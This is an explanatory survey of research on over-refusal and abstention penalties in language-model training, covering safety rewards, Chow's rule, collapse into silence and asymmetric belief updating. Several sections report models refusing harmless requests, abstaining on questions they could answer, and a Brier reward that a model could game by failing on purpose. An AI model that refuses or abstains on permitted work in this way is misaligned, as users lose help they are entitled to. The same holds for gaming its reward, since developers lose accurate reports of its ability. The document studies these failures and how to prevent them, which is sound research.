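*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), which covers conversations about images and text, comes closest to testing whether over-refusal in reinforcement learning results simply from giving helpfulness too little weight. The model's reward combined a safety score with a helpfulness score, and the weight on helpfulness was zero, 0.1, 1, 10 or infinity. Raising the weight should have made the model more useful if that explanation were right, but weights of 1 and 10 worsened both measures in the test. The paper suggests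 that the model had learned to refuse first and then explain, and that weighting helpfulness heavily disrupted this sequence. Both measures apply to whole conversations, including harmful ones, so the result doesn't show how often the model would refuse a harmless request.

Researchers can also push a trained model towards refusal by altering its activations. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found 11 directions in a model's activations that corresponded to different kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or admitting that a request was incomplete. They strengthened each one while the model answered 200 prompts, half of them harmless. With every direction, the model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, until it refused nearly all of them. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model phrased its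 refusals.

If a larger L affected a model as indiscriminately as adding a fixed quantity to its activations does, over-refusal would rise with L. But training, unlike that intervention, can teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Testing whether over-refusal rises with L would require training one model on the same mix of prompts under several values of L and counting its refusals on a test such as XSTest, which none of these experiments does. In theory, L should matter most when the model can't tell whether a request is harmful, or when the judge flags harmless answers.

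### Mixing in the right harmless prompts

Harmless training prompts help most when they resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general prompts from the Alpaca dataset with 248 prompts they made by removing the harmful intent from harmful training prompts. They tested each set with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, where a rule-based check scored each answer as harmful or not. The table shows the results for the altered Llama 3 model. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests.

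| Training | Harmless prompts used | Koala refused | GSM8K refused | Hard OR-Bench refused | HEx-PHI answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| Supervised | General | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Supervised | Matched | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | General | 6.7% | 0% | 98.5% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | Matched | 4.4% | 0% | 57.1% | 9.7% |

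After supervised training with the general prompts, the model refused almost every school maths problem. After reinforcement learning with the same prompts, it still answered maths problems, and almost all the harmless requests it wrongly refused were ones that sound risky. One likely reason is that the reinforcement learning also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. A designer who tested this model only on everyday requests would miss these refusals.

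The matched prompts did much better under both methods, even though there were about 90 times fewer of them, but they also made the model somewhat less safe. With reinforcement learning, it answered 9.7% of the HEx-PHI requests instead of 0.3%, and 25% instead of 8% of another set of harmful requests. How closely the prompts matched mattered a great deal. When Xue and colleagues used looser rewrites in supervised training, refusals of Koala requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, about the same as with the general prompts.

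### Rewarding answers that are both safe and useful

Training on harmless prompts won't help much if a refusal still scores well on them. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes a different reward for each kind of prompt. A reward model scores every answer for safety, usefulness and honesty. The reward gives priority to safety on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones it is the lowest of the three scores, so a high safety score can't make up for a useless answer. For example, a refusal that scores 1 for safety, 0 for usefulness and 1 for honesty has an average score of 0.67 but gets a reward of 0.

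This method requires sorting the training prompts into harmful and harmless, which is hard for subjects like biology or computer security because the same question may come from a student or an attacker. With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI adopted safe completions, an approach that trains the model based on the content of its answers instead of trying to classify the person's intent. The model should be as helpful as it can within the limits of the safety policy. For instance, it might explain how a type of attack works without giving instructions that someone could follow.

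Safe completions give the model a third option besides answering in full and refusing. Suppose a request has a 20% chance of being harmful, with g = 1 and L = 9. A full answer is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the model should refuse if that is the only alternative. If it can also give a general answer that is worth 0.6 to an honest user and is no use to an attacker, that answer is the best choice, with an expected value of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Raising L to 999 doesn't change this, because the general answer never incurs the penalty. The exact size of the penalty therefore matters less, provided that the judge can recognise a safe partial answer.

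### Training models to think about ambiguous requests

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made, when it ought to help the model tell a dangerous question from one that only sounds dangerous. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and scored both the reasoning and the final answer. The models rarely considered a harmful reading in any detail. When they did, their final answers also tended to be more harmful.

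Kim and Kumar conclude that these models either shut down at the first sign of danger or follow a dangerous idea too far, and that both contribute to over-refusal. The evidence is indirect because all the prompts were plainly harmful. A model can reasonably refuse such prompts without much thought, and it might reason more carefully about ambiguous ones.

They then trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to examine the possible readings of a request before answering it safely. The training included harmless prompts to keep the model from refusing every request. Their test score combined the model's resistance to attacks with the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests it answered on XSTest and two similar tests. The model scored 0.930 out of 1, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for its final answer and 0.909 for an earlier model with 7 billion parameters.

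Kim and Kumar report less over-refusal than in the other models they tested, but the combined score measures over-refusal poorly. The score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the squared rates of resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. A model that resisted every attack and refused every harmless request would still score 0.71.

*SAVeR²* (2026) rewards the reasoning itself, which is a more direct approach. On a harmless prompt that sounds risky, the model earns reward for explaining why the request is harmless and for giving an answer that agrees with this explanation. Requiring this agreement also addresses the rubber-stamp problem, because the model loses reward if it correctly decides that a request is harmless and then refuses it.

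### How much do current models over-refuse?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra was safer on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings. OpenAI measures safety on Production Benchmarks, which it built from difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The models also differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't be credited to safe completions alone.

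Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, covers two versions of the same model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's standard safety tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. A few months earlier, Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity in Claude Code, a programming tool, and found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

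Users may see more refusals than such results suggest, because some developers also run separate classifiers that block requests before the model can answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives figures from two outside testers of Claude Fable 5, which passes some blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of economically useful work. Most of the rerouted tasks were science questions. Vals AI reported that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions ended in refusals.

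We can learn little from these figures about rewards in training, since the classifiers are separate from the model, but the developer faces the same choice of threshold. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. These classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to intervene than Claude Opus 5's.

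## Does penalising wrong answers teach a model when not to answer?

Penalising wrong answers is the easiest way to study how the size of a penalty affects a language model, because a program can check the answers to most factual questions, whereas people often disagree about whether a request is harmful. The model either answers each question or abstains, usually by writing "I don't know", and researchers can count how often it abstains and how often its answers are right.

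The usual rule again gives 1 for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the model should answer only if its probability of being right, q, is above L/(1 + L). Che and colleagues call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The threshold is 82% when L is 4.5 and 91% when L is 10.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models invent answers because training and most tests reward guessing. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that guesses blindly among four options gains 0.25 points on average, while abstaining gains 0. If each wrong answer loses one point (L = 1), the same guess loses 0.5 on average. They trace the first invented answers to the stage when a model learns to imitate text: if it can't tell false statements from facts, it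 will produce some false ones. Grading then gives developers no reason to train the guessing away. They propose changing how established benchmarks score uncertain answers, because new tests for invented answers would not change the leaderboards that developers compete on.

That is a proposal about tests, but other researchers have used the same rule as a training reward. Stating the penalty in the prompt, without training on it, has little effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scoring rule with the penalty L set to 1, 5, 25 or 100, and asked them to maximise their expected score. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained at any penalty. Their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%, and at L = 100 even a 6% error rate gives an average score of about −5. On harder science questions, GPT-4o abstained on 21% at L = 100, compared with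 5% when the prompt named no penalty. Newer models may respond better to a stated penalty.

### Training with L = 1

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. They compared the rule at L = 1 with an accuracy-only reward, which gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Each table cell gives the percentage of right answers, then the percentage of wrong ones. The rest are abstentions.

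| Model | Before training | Accuracy reward | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, with retrieved documents | 48.8 / 43.5 | 60.3 / 39.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1, from memory | 40.1 / 44.5 | 42.8 / 57.2 | 38.7 / 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5, with retrieved documents | 49.0 / 38.4 | 53.7 / 45.3 | 50.4 / 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5, from memory | 30.6 / 48.1 | 35.3 / 64.5 | 24.9 / 8.7 |

The accuracy reward nearly eliminated abstention. Under the rule with L = 1, Llama gave about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than under the accuracy reward when it had documents to read. Qwen, answering from memory, gave about 10 fewer right answers and 56 fewer wrong ones. Most of the abstentions were also appropriate. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, Llama with L = 1 abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained for accuracy was wrong on nearly all of them.

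Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. This is another way of varying L, because only the differences between the three rewards matter. If abstaining earns r, the equivalent penalty is (1 + r)/(1 − r).

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent L | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
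| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but they judged all three models by right answers minus wrong answers, which is the score for L = 1. If each wrong answer did three times as much harm, the last model would be the best. The table is better evidence that adjusting the penalty gradually changes how readily a model answers, at least over this narrow range. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of reward on medical and mathematical questions, with settings equivalent to L between 0.03 and 1.86.

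In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on the plain rule by using the model's own success rate. During training, the model gives eight responses to each question. If a fraction p of the attempted answers are right, the method adds 1 − 2p to the training signal for every abstention in the group. This encourages abstaining when most attempts fail and discourages it when most succeed. The threshold stays at 50%, but training pushes the model more strongly towards the correct side of it.

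The gain over the plain rule was small. Pan and colleagues tested both methods on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises and questions that nobody can answer. Their method had the better abstention score on 17 of 31 datasets and the better accuracy on 11 of 24. They trained each method only once, so these differences could easily be due to chance. In the abstract, they report that their method had the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but they name only three when discussing the main results. Their work is still further evidence that a model trained with L = 1 can remain willing to answer.

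### What happens as L grows

*Honesty over Accuracy* tests much larger penalties, training a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter model for each value of L. Its main set of real questions comes from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| L | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
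| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising L from 0 to 1 gave by far the best trade-off, removing almost half the wrong answers while losing less than one right answer per 100 problems. Raising it from 5 to 10 also removed about half of the remaining wrong answers, but lost 19 right answers per 100 problems. That can still be worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good.

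The paper checked whether the models abstained on the right problems by looking at how the copy trained with L = 0 did on them. That copy solved 88.5% of problems overall, but only 34% of those on which the L = 1 copy usually abstained. It solved 75% of those on which the L = 10 copy usually abstained. This is still below the 91% threshold, so a model facing that penalty should abstain on these problems as a group.

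Large penalties caused more trouble on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With L between 1 and 5, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reduced its wrong answers from about 15% to below 2%, mostly by abstaining on the harder puzzles. With L = 10, it went through a phase of abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, then recovered within a few hundred steps and abstained on about 10% of them. With L = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. (One caption in the appendix gives much higher error rates for what appear to be the same runs, so the MATH figures are more dependable.)

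The model trained with L = 20 was over-cautious even by the standard of its own reward. Abstaining on everything scores 0, while the model trained with L = 10, which started from the same weights, averages 0.56 per puzzle when graded with L = 20. Training therefore failed to reach a much better policy that was within the model's abilities.

The start of training may explain part of this failure. At first, about a quarter of the model's attempts at easy puzzles and 90% of its attempts at hard ones ran past the length limit. Each unfinished answer incurred a penalty of 1.5L, or 30 when L = 20. At that setting, even a model that solved every easy puzzle it finished would have averaged 0.75 − 0.25 × 30 = −6.75. Like the clumsy agent beside the hazard, the model scored better by not trying. It could later have learned to write shorter solutions, but only if it kept attempting puzzles.

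Even the L = 10 model abstained on some puzzles it should have attempted. On one, the L = 0 model was right every time, while the L = 10 model abstained 72% of the time. In one transcript, the L = 10 model followed the same reasoning as the L = 0 model but gave up one step before the solution, citing the time it had spent. The paper examined 44 abstentions, and in 59% of them the model gave this kind of reason. A long search is a reasonable sign that a puzzle is hard, but the model may still have a good chance of being right.

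A model can abstain on nearly every question without being over-cautious. On medical questions, the L = 0 model was right only half the time. With L = 5, the model answered 7% of questions and got 87% of those right, for an average score of less than 0.02 per question. With L = 10, it abstained on 99.6% of questions. It had very little to gain by answering, because few of its answers could have cleared the 91% threshold.

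Over-caution also does less harm when another model can take the question. *Honesty over Accuracy* gave each MATH problem to the L = 10 model first, then passed it to the L = 5, 2, 1 and 0 models in turn until one answered. The chain got 90.0% of problems right, slightly more than the L = 0 model alone, with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem, but its error rate was back up to 10%. Stopping the chain before the L = 0 model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong.

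### How abstaining can take over

Che and colleagues explain how a model can stop answering questions to which it knows the answer. Suppose the model first decides whether to answer, and does so with probability p. Inside the network, a number v = log(p/(1 − p)) sets this probability. If each question had its own v, training would change it in proportion to

p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where m is the expected score for answering, q − L(1 − q). The other term in the brackets is the anchor. Training for language models often includes such a term to hold the model near its starting point, here v₀, and β sets its strength.

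As v falls, the anchor pulls harder inside the brackets, but the factor p(1 − p), which multiplies both the anchor and the reward, shrinks much faster. It falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to 12,500 times less when p is 0.00002. If the model could answer a question well, m is positive and training still pushes p upwards, but too weakly to have any practical effect. Robots that stop attempting a task similarly lose their feedback. Surprisingly, the anchor fails too, although developers rely on it to prevent this kind of drift. According to Che and colleagues, an anchor that measured the distance between the two models in the opposite direction would keep pulling, but that is not the usual choice.

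The shrinking factor explains why a silent model stays silent, but something else has to silence it first. In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, this requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The decisions on different questions depend on the same weights, through a signal of limited range. Training that discourages answers to hard questions then discourages answers to easy ones as well.
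- Abstaining is a separate action that the model can choose during training.

If any of these is missing, the collapse doesn't happen. For example, a model with a separate adjustable number for each question learns something very close to Chow's rule.

The mix of questions in the experiments easily met the first condition. The model was right 15–35% of the time on four fifths of them and at least 90% of the time on the rest, and L was 4.5. Taking 25% and 95% as typical, answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question, abstaining on everything scores 0, and following Chow's rule perfectly scores about 0.15. Going from answering everything to refusing everything therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement. The average reward also rises steadily towards zero as the model learns to refuse, so training looks successful unless someone checks how many questions the model still answers.

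Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on this mixture. They made the first word of every response a choice between answering and refusing, so they could directly read the probability of answering. In all three runs, the median probability on 500 other questions from the easy group fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000.

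The model could still answer the questions correctly. When Che and colleagues forced it to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout training. In each run, its accuracy stayed reliably above the 82% threshold on at least 432 of the 500 questions, based on 256 forced answers per question at every check.

A control run gives good evidence that penalties on hard questions stopped the models from answering easy ones. It used the same questions and random numbers and kept the anchor, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. By the end of training, the reward's push on the weights had fallen to zero in the collapsed models, and the anchor's was below one billionth. In the control run, the reward's push was still strong. These measurements fit the explanation of why the models stayed silent.

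A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, but later partly recovered. Its probability of answering the easy questions stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then rose somewhere between steps 6,300 and 7,900. By the end the median was back at 1.0, but the average was only 0.65 because many easy questions still went unanswered. So the collapse is not always permanent, but a developer who stopped training at step 5,000 would have a model that answered almost nothing. This was a single run, so the timing of the recovery could vary a lot.

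### A normalisation that can erase the penalty

Changing L doesn't always change the training signal. Many developers use a method called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight responses, and seven of them abstain. The eighth is wrong and receives −L. The average is −L/8 and the standard deviation is √7 L/8, so after normalisation the wrong answer's signal is

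(−L + L/8) / (√7 L/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

L has cancelled out. A right answer in the same position gets +2.65, so training has the same effect as if L were 1, whatever value the designer chose. Che and colleagues show that this happens once the model answers much less often than once per group. With L = 4.5, the designer wants the model to abstain unless it is at least 82% sure, but in this case training encourages it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

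They confirmed the effect by training a small decision rule on fixed outputs from a language model, where L = 4 and L = 9 gave the same signal. They have not shown how much the effect changes a fully trained model. It can't have caused the collapses described above, because those runs used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The method in *Honesty over Accuracy* doesn't either, so its larger penalties kept their size. Wei and colleagues did use GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, but they set L = 1, so there was no larger penalty for the division to cancel.

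### Why the successful models kept answering

Che and colleagues suggest that the successful experiments avoided collapse because answering everything would probably have gained points on average. With L = 1, a model gains points on average if it is right more than half the time, which is easier when it has documents to read. Wei and colleagues' results for models with documents fit this explanation. Under the accuracy reward, which made these models answer nearly everything, they were right 60% and 54% of the time.

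The results from memory don't fit so well. There, the models were right only 43% and 35% of the time after the same kind of training, so answering every question would have lost points with L = 1. Yet the models trained with L = 1 still answered 39% and 25% of questions correctly. Unless the training questions were much easier than the test questions, losing points on average isn't enough to cause a collapse.

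The size of the loss may matter. Llama would have lost 0.14 points per question by answering everything from memory, and Qwen 0.29, compared with about 2.4 in Che and colleagues' mixture. Wei and colleagues' models also didn't have to make a forced choice at the first word, and Che and colleagues say they haven't tested refusals of this freer kind.

The experiments with larger penalties support the same interpretation. On MATH, the L = 0 model was right 88.5% of the time, so answering everything gains points until L reaches about 7.7. On the logic puzzles, the break-even point is about 5. Those models behaved well with L up to 5, and heavy or temporary over-abstention appeared only at 10 and above. The medical questions are again an exception. Their break-even point is about 1, but the models trained with L = 2 and L = 5 still picked out some questions they could answer well.

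Before training, a designer can estimate the average score the model would get with the chosen L if it answered every training question. If that score is far below zero, the share of questions answered deserves more attention than the average reward. Such scores may be common on difficult material. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of factual knowledge scored with L = 1. At its launch, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

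The evidence for collapse is still narrow. Both models came from one family, the questions had short factual answers, and Che and colleagues built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points. Their experiments used ordinary language models, in which the same weights determine both whether the model answers and what it says, but their proof doesn't cover such models. They show that the rule can fail badly under conditions a developer might plausibly meet, but not how often it fails in practice.

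### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is a Brier score. Its average is best when c equals q, the true probability of being right, so the model has no reason to exaggerate or to be modest. Once training is over, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below L/(1 + L). Since the model always answers during training, it can't fall silent and stop learning.

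The weight α on correctness has to be greater than 1. Without the correctness term, a model could earn more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. If it is right 30% of the time and reports c = 0.3, its average Brier reward is 0.79, but if it deliberately fails and reports c = 0, it gets 1. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average, while the deliberate failure still earns 1.

Che and colleagues used α = 2 and trained on the same mixture that had caused the collapse. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage (the share of questions on which the model's confidence cleared the threshold) rose from 47% to 78–81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05.

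Part of this improvement came from better answers rather than better judgement about when to answer. The model practised every question for 8,000 steps, whereas the collapsed model stopped practising almost at once. The smaller model's reported confidence was also too low at the start, since the 47% was for questions it got right more than 90% of the time. A small added component read the confidence from the network's internal state, and Che and colleagues did not test whether a model that states its confidence in words would do as well.

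In *Honesty over Accuracy*, by contrast, models trained directly with a penalty scored higher at every L from 1 to 10 than a model trained to state its confidence in words, with the threshold applied afterwards. The confidence-trained model learned to solve MATH problems using a reward for correctness plus a Brier score. At L = 10, both kinds of model gave wrong answers to fewer than 3% of problems, but the penalised model solved 63% and the confidence-trained model solved 43%.

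The stated confidences seem to have been too coarse. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, and raising it again to 91% removed nearly half of the correct answers. A threshold works only if the stated confidences near it are accurate, and the largest penalties put the threshold close to 100%. The comparison also used MATH, where direct penalties are safest because answering every problem either gains points or, at L = 10, loses only about a quarter of a point per problem. On a mixture like Che and colleagues', the result might well be reversed.

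In either case, if a model reports its confidence, a developer can change L without training another model. *Honesty over Accuracy* instead trained one model with a varying penalty and stated the current value in the prompt, which worked poorly. Raising the stated L from 0 to 10 changed that model's abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for separately trained models.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply the threshold while the model is still reasoning. They leave the language model unchanged and train a small network to read its internal state and estimate, after every word or part of a word, the probability that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below the chosen threshold, the model stops and abstains. Phi-3, a small model, got only 16% of olympiad problems right. With the threshold set so that it abandoned 90%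 of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% when other methods chose which problems to abandon. But it also lost about three in five of the right answers it would otherwise have produced.

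## What is asymmetric belief updating, and does it make a learner cautious?

Asymmetric belief updating, in which an estimate moves further after bad news than after good news, is a way to make an agent cautious without changing the penalty L. In theory it works reliably, as long as the learner keeps receiving news. But in most experiments, learners seem to update more after good news. A learner that avoids options that have led to bad outcomes also becomes cautious, even if it updates equally after good and bad news.

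### The ordinary update and the asymmetric one

Many learning programs keep a running estimate and correct it after every outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (outcome − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and the step size (or learning rate) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent estimates a 5% risk of harm, counts harm as 1 and a safe outcome as 0, and uses a step size of 0.1. One harm would raise its estimate to 14.5%, and one safe outcome would instead lower it to 4.5%. Over many outcomes, the estimate fluctuates around the true frequency.

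The asymmetric version uses a step size of η for good news and kη for bad news, where k is the learning-rate ratio. With k = 4, the same harm raises the estimate from 5% to 43%, while a safe outcome still lowers it only to 4.5%.

To see where this leads, let p be the true probability of harm and x the estimate. Harm pushes the estimate up by kη(1 − x), and a safe outcome pushes it down by ηx. The two pushes balance on average when pk(1 − x) = (1 − p)x, which gives

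x = kp/(kp + 1 − p)

With p = 5% and k = 4, the estimate tends to 0.20/1.15, or about 17%.

| True risk | Estimate with k = 1/4 | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3.9% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% | 34% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 20% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 91% |

The rule multiplies the odds of harm by k. A risk of zero stays at zero, so the learner doesn't come to expect harm where there is none. But it exaggerates real risks, and more experience won't correct this, because the estimate settles at 17% however much data the learner gets.

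With a fixed step size, the estimate keeps fluctuating. If η is 0.1 and k is 4, a single harm raises it from 17% to 50%, and about ten safe outcomes bring it back down. The estimate settles only if the steps shrink as experience accumulates.

Now suppose a violation gets a reward of −9 and a success gets +1, so the learner should act only when the risk of a violation is below 10%. A learner with k = 4 estimates a 5% risk as 17% and declines, although the action is worth taking. It acts only when the true risk is below 2.7%, which is the same cut-off it would have if its beliefs were accurate and the penalty were four times as large.

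### Learning about rewards: expectiles

Most reinforcement learning agents estimate how much reward an action will bring, rather than how likely it is to cause harm. The same rule applies, but bad news is now any reward lower than the agent expected.

Suppose an action gives a reward of 0, 10 or 20 with equal probability. An ordinary learner settles on the mean, 10, but a learner with k = 3 settles on 6. At that value, the good surprises of 4 and 14 add up to 18, which balances the one bad surprise of 6, counted three times.

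A number that balances surprises in this way is called an expectile. It is the value v for which the average amount by which rewards exceed v equals k times the average amount by which they fall short of it. Like the mean, an expectile minimises the average squared error, but with shortfalls weighted k times as heavily. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) proves that asymmetric updating converges to the expectile with probability one, provided the rewards are bounded and independent and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

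Bellini and colleagues also show that these learners end up valuing gambles exactly as people do in an economic theory of disappointment that Faruk Gul published in 1991. This gives a way to measure k from choices alone. Find the chance of winning a prize that a learner values as much as half the prize for certain. That chance is k/(k + 1), so a learner with k = 3 needs a 75% chance. (The value of the prize here is whatever it is worth to the learner, which may not be proportional to money.)

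Asymmetric updating makes a learner avoid unpredictable rewards, whether or not they involve harm. If an action gives a reward of 10 or 30 with equal probability, a learner with k = 3 values it at 15 and prefers a certain 16, although neither choice can lead to anything bad. An action that always does the same amount of damage gets no extra weight, because its outcome is predictable. Asymmetric updating therefore protects against rule violations only where the violations are what make rewards unpredictable.

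In a task with many steps, the agent learns from the state it reaches as well as from the reward. Its prediction error, called a temporal difference, is the reward it just received plus the discounted value it assigns to the new state, minus the value it had assigned to the old one. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) applied the asymmetry to these errors by multiplying the positive ones by 1 − κ and the negative ones by 1 + κ. The ratio k is then (1 + κ)/(1 − κ), so κ = 0.6 corresponds to k = 4. They proved that versions of several standard learning methods still converge under this rule.

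Pessimism compounds when a learner applies the asymmetry at every step. Suppose a task has 70 steps, each with a 1% chance of failure, and pays 1 at the end. The true chance of finishing is 49%. A learner with k = 4 treats each step as a 3.9% risk, so it values the task as if its chance of finishing were about 6%. If it learned only from the final result of each attempt, that figure would be about 20%.

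Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to curved transformations of the prediction error. Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule, with its two straight segments, is a special case. Some curves make a learner exaggerate small probabilities of a good outcome and underrate large ones, as people often do. Shen and colleagues' method fit people's choices in an investment task significantly better than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

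### Do people learn more from bad news?

People usually seem to do the opposite. In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017) had people choose repeatedly between options with unknown chances of paying out. Researchers can't observe step sizes directly, so they look for the values that best reproduce a person's sequence of choices. The best-fitting step size was larger for better-than-expected outcomes than for worse-than-expected ones, so k was below 1.

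Others have found the same pattern. In the two experiments of *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions*, 88% and 92% of participants had a higher estimated learning rate for positive errors than for negative ones. The review *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* reports that the asymmetry generally appears across tasks and species.

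There are exceptions. *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* fitted learning rates to a series of predictions instead of choices and found higher rates for negative errors. Learning rates also differ between people. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* cites a 2012 study by Niv and colleagues in which people with a larger learning rate for bad news tended to avoid risk. The theory predicts this, but a correlation can't show that the learning rates caused the caution.

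### Language models in a casino

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) ran a version of Lefebvre and colleagues' task on Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. A prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each. Each machine had either a 25% or a 75% chance of paying half a dollar, and otherwise paid nothing. The model made 96 choices, and the researchers added the result of each one to the prompt before the next. The model's weights never changed, so anything it learned from the results came from reading them in the prompt.

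Over 50 runs, the best-fitting step sizes were 0.87 for good news and 0.10 for bad news, which makes k about 0.11. Taken literally, those step sizes imply an average estimate of 74% for a machine that pays 25% of the time. People showed a smaller asymmetry in the same direction.

The pattern changed when the model was also shown what the other machine would have paid. It still learned more from good news than from bad about the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad news about the other machine. Both tendencies favour the choice already made, which is why psychologists call the combination confirmation bias. This is a problem for a designer who wants caution, because the learner would underrate the dangers of what it is already doing and exaggerate the dangers of the alternatives, including safer ones.

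In a third version, some results came from visits when "someone else" was playing. The model seemed to learn equally from good and bad news on those visits, but on its own visits the step sizes were 0.35 for good news and 0.08 for bad news. So changing the wording of a prompt can alter the apparent asymmetry, at least in this model.

More recent models have been tested on a harder task, in which the better option keeps changing. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.2 choose between two planets 250 times per run. Each choice won or lost 100 coins. Either one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%, or both won 50% of the time. The odds changed once the model had mostly chosen the target planet, or after 16 trials at the latest. The models were told that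 the odds could change but not when.

The table compares each model's averages over 200 runs with existing data from people. In these runs, the next set of odds is drawn at random. The last column is the expected loss from wrong choices after a change.

| Player | Switched after a loss | Choices before leaving the old planet | Coins lost after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27.4 | 460 |
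| Gemini-3 Flash | 21% | 10.1 | 317 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 10.9 | 369 |
| People | 50% | 2.9 | 354 |

All three models almost always stayed after a win, and they switched after a loss much less often than people did. (DeepSeek's 27.4 overstates its mistakes. No set of odds lasts more than 16 trials, so the count must run on into later periods, when the old planet was often no longer the worse one.)

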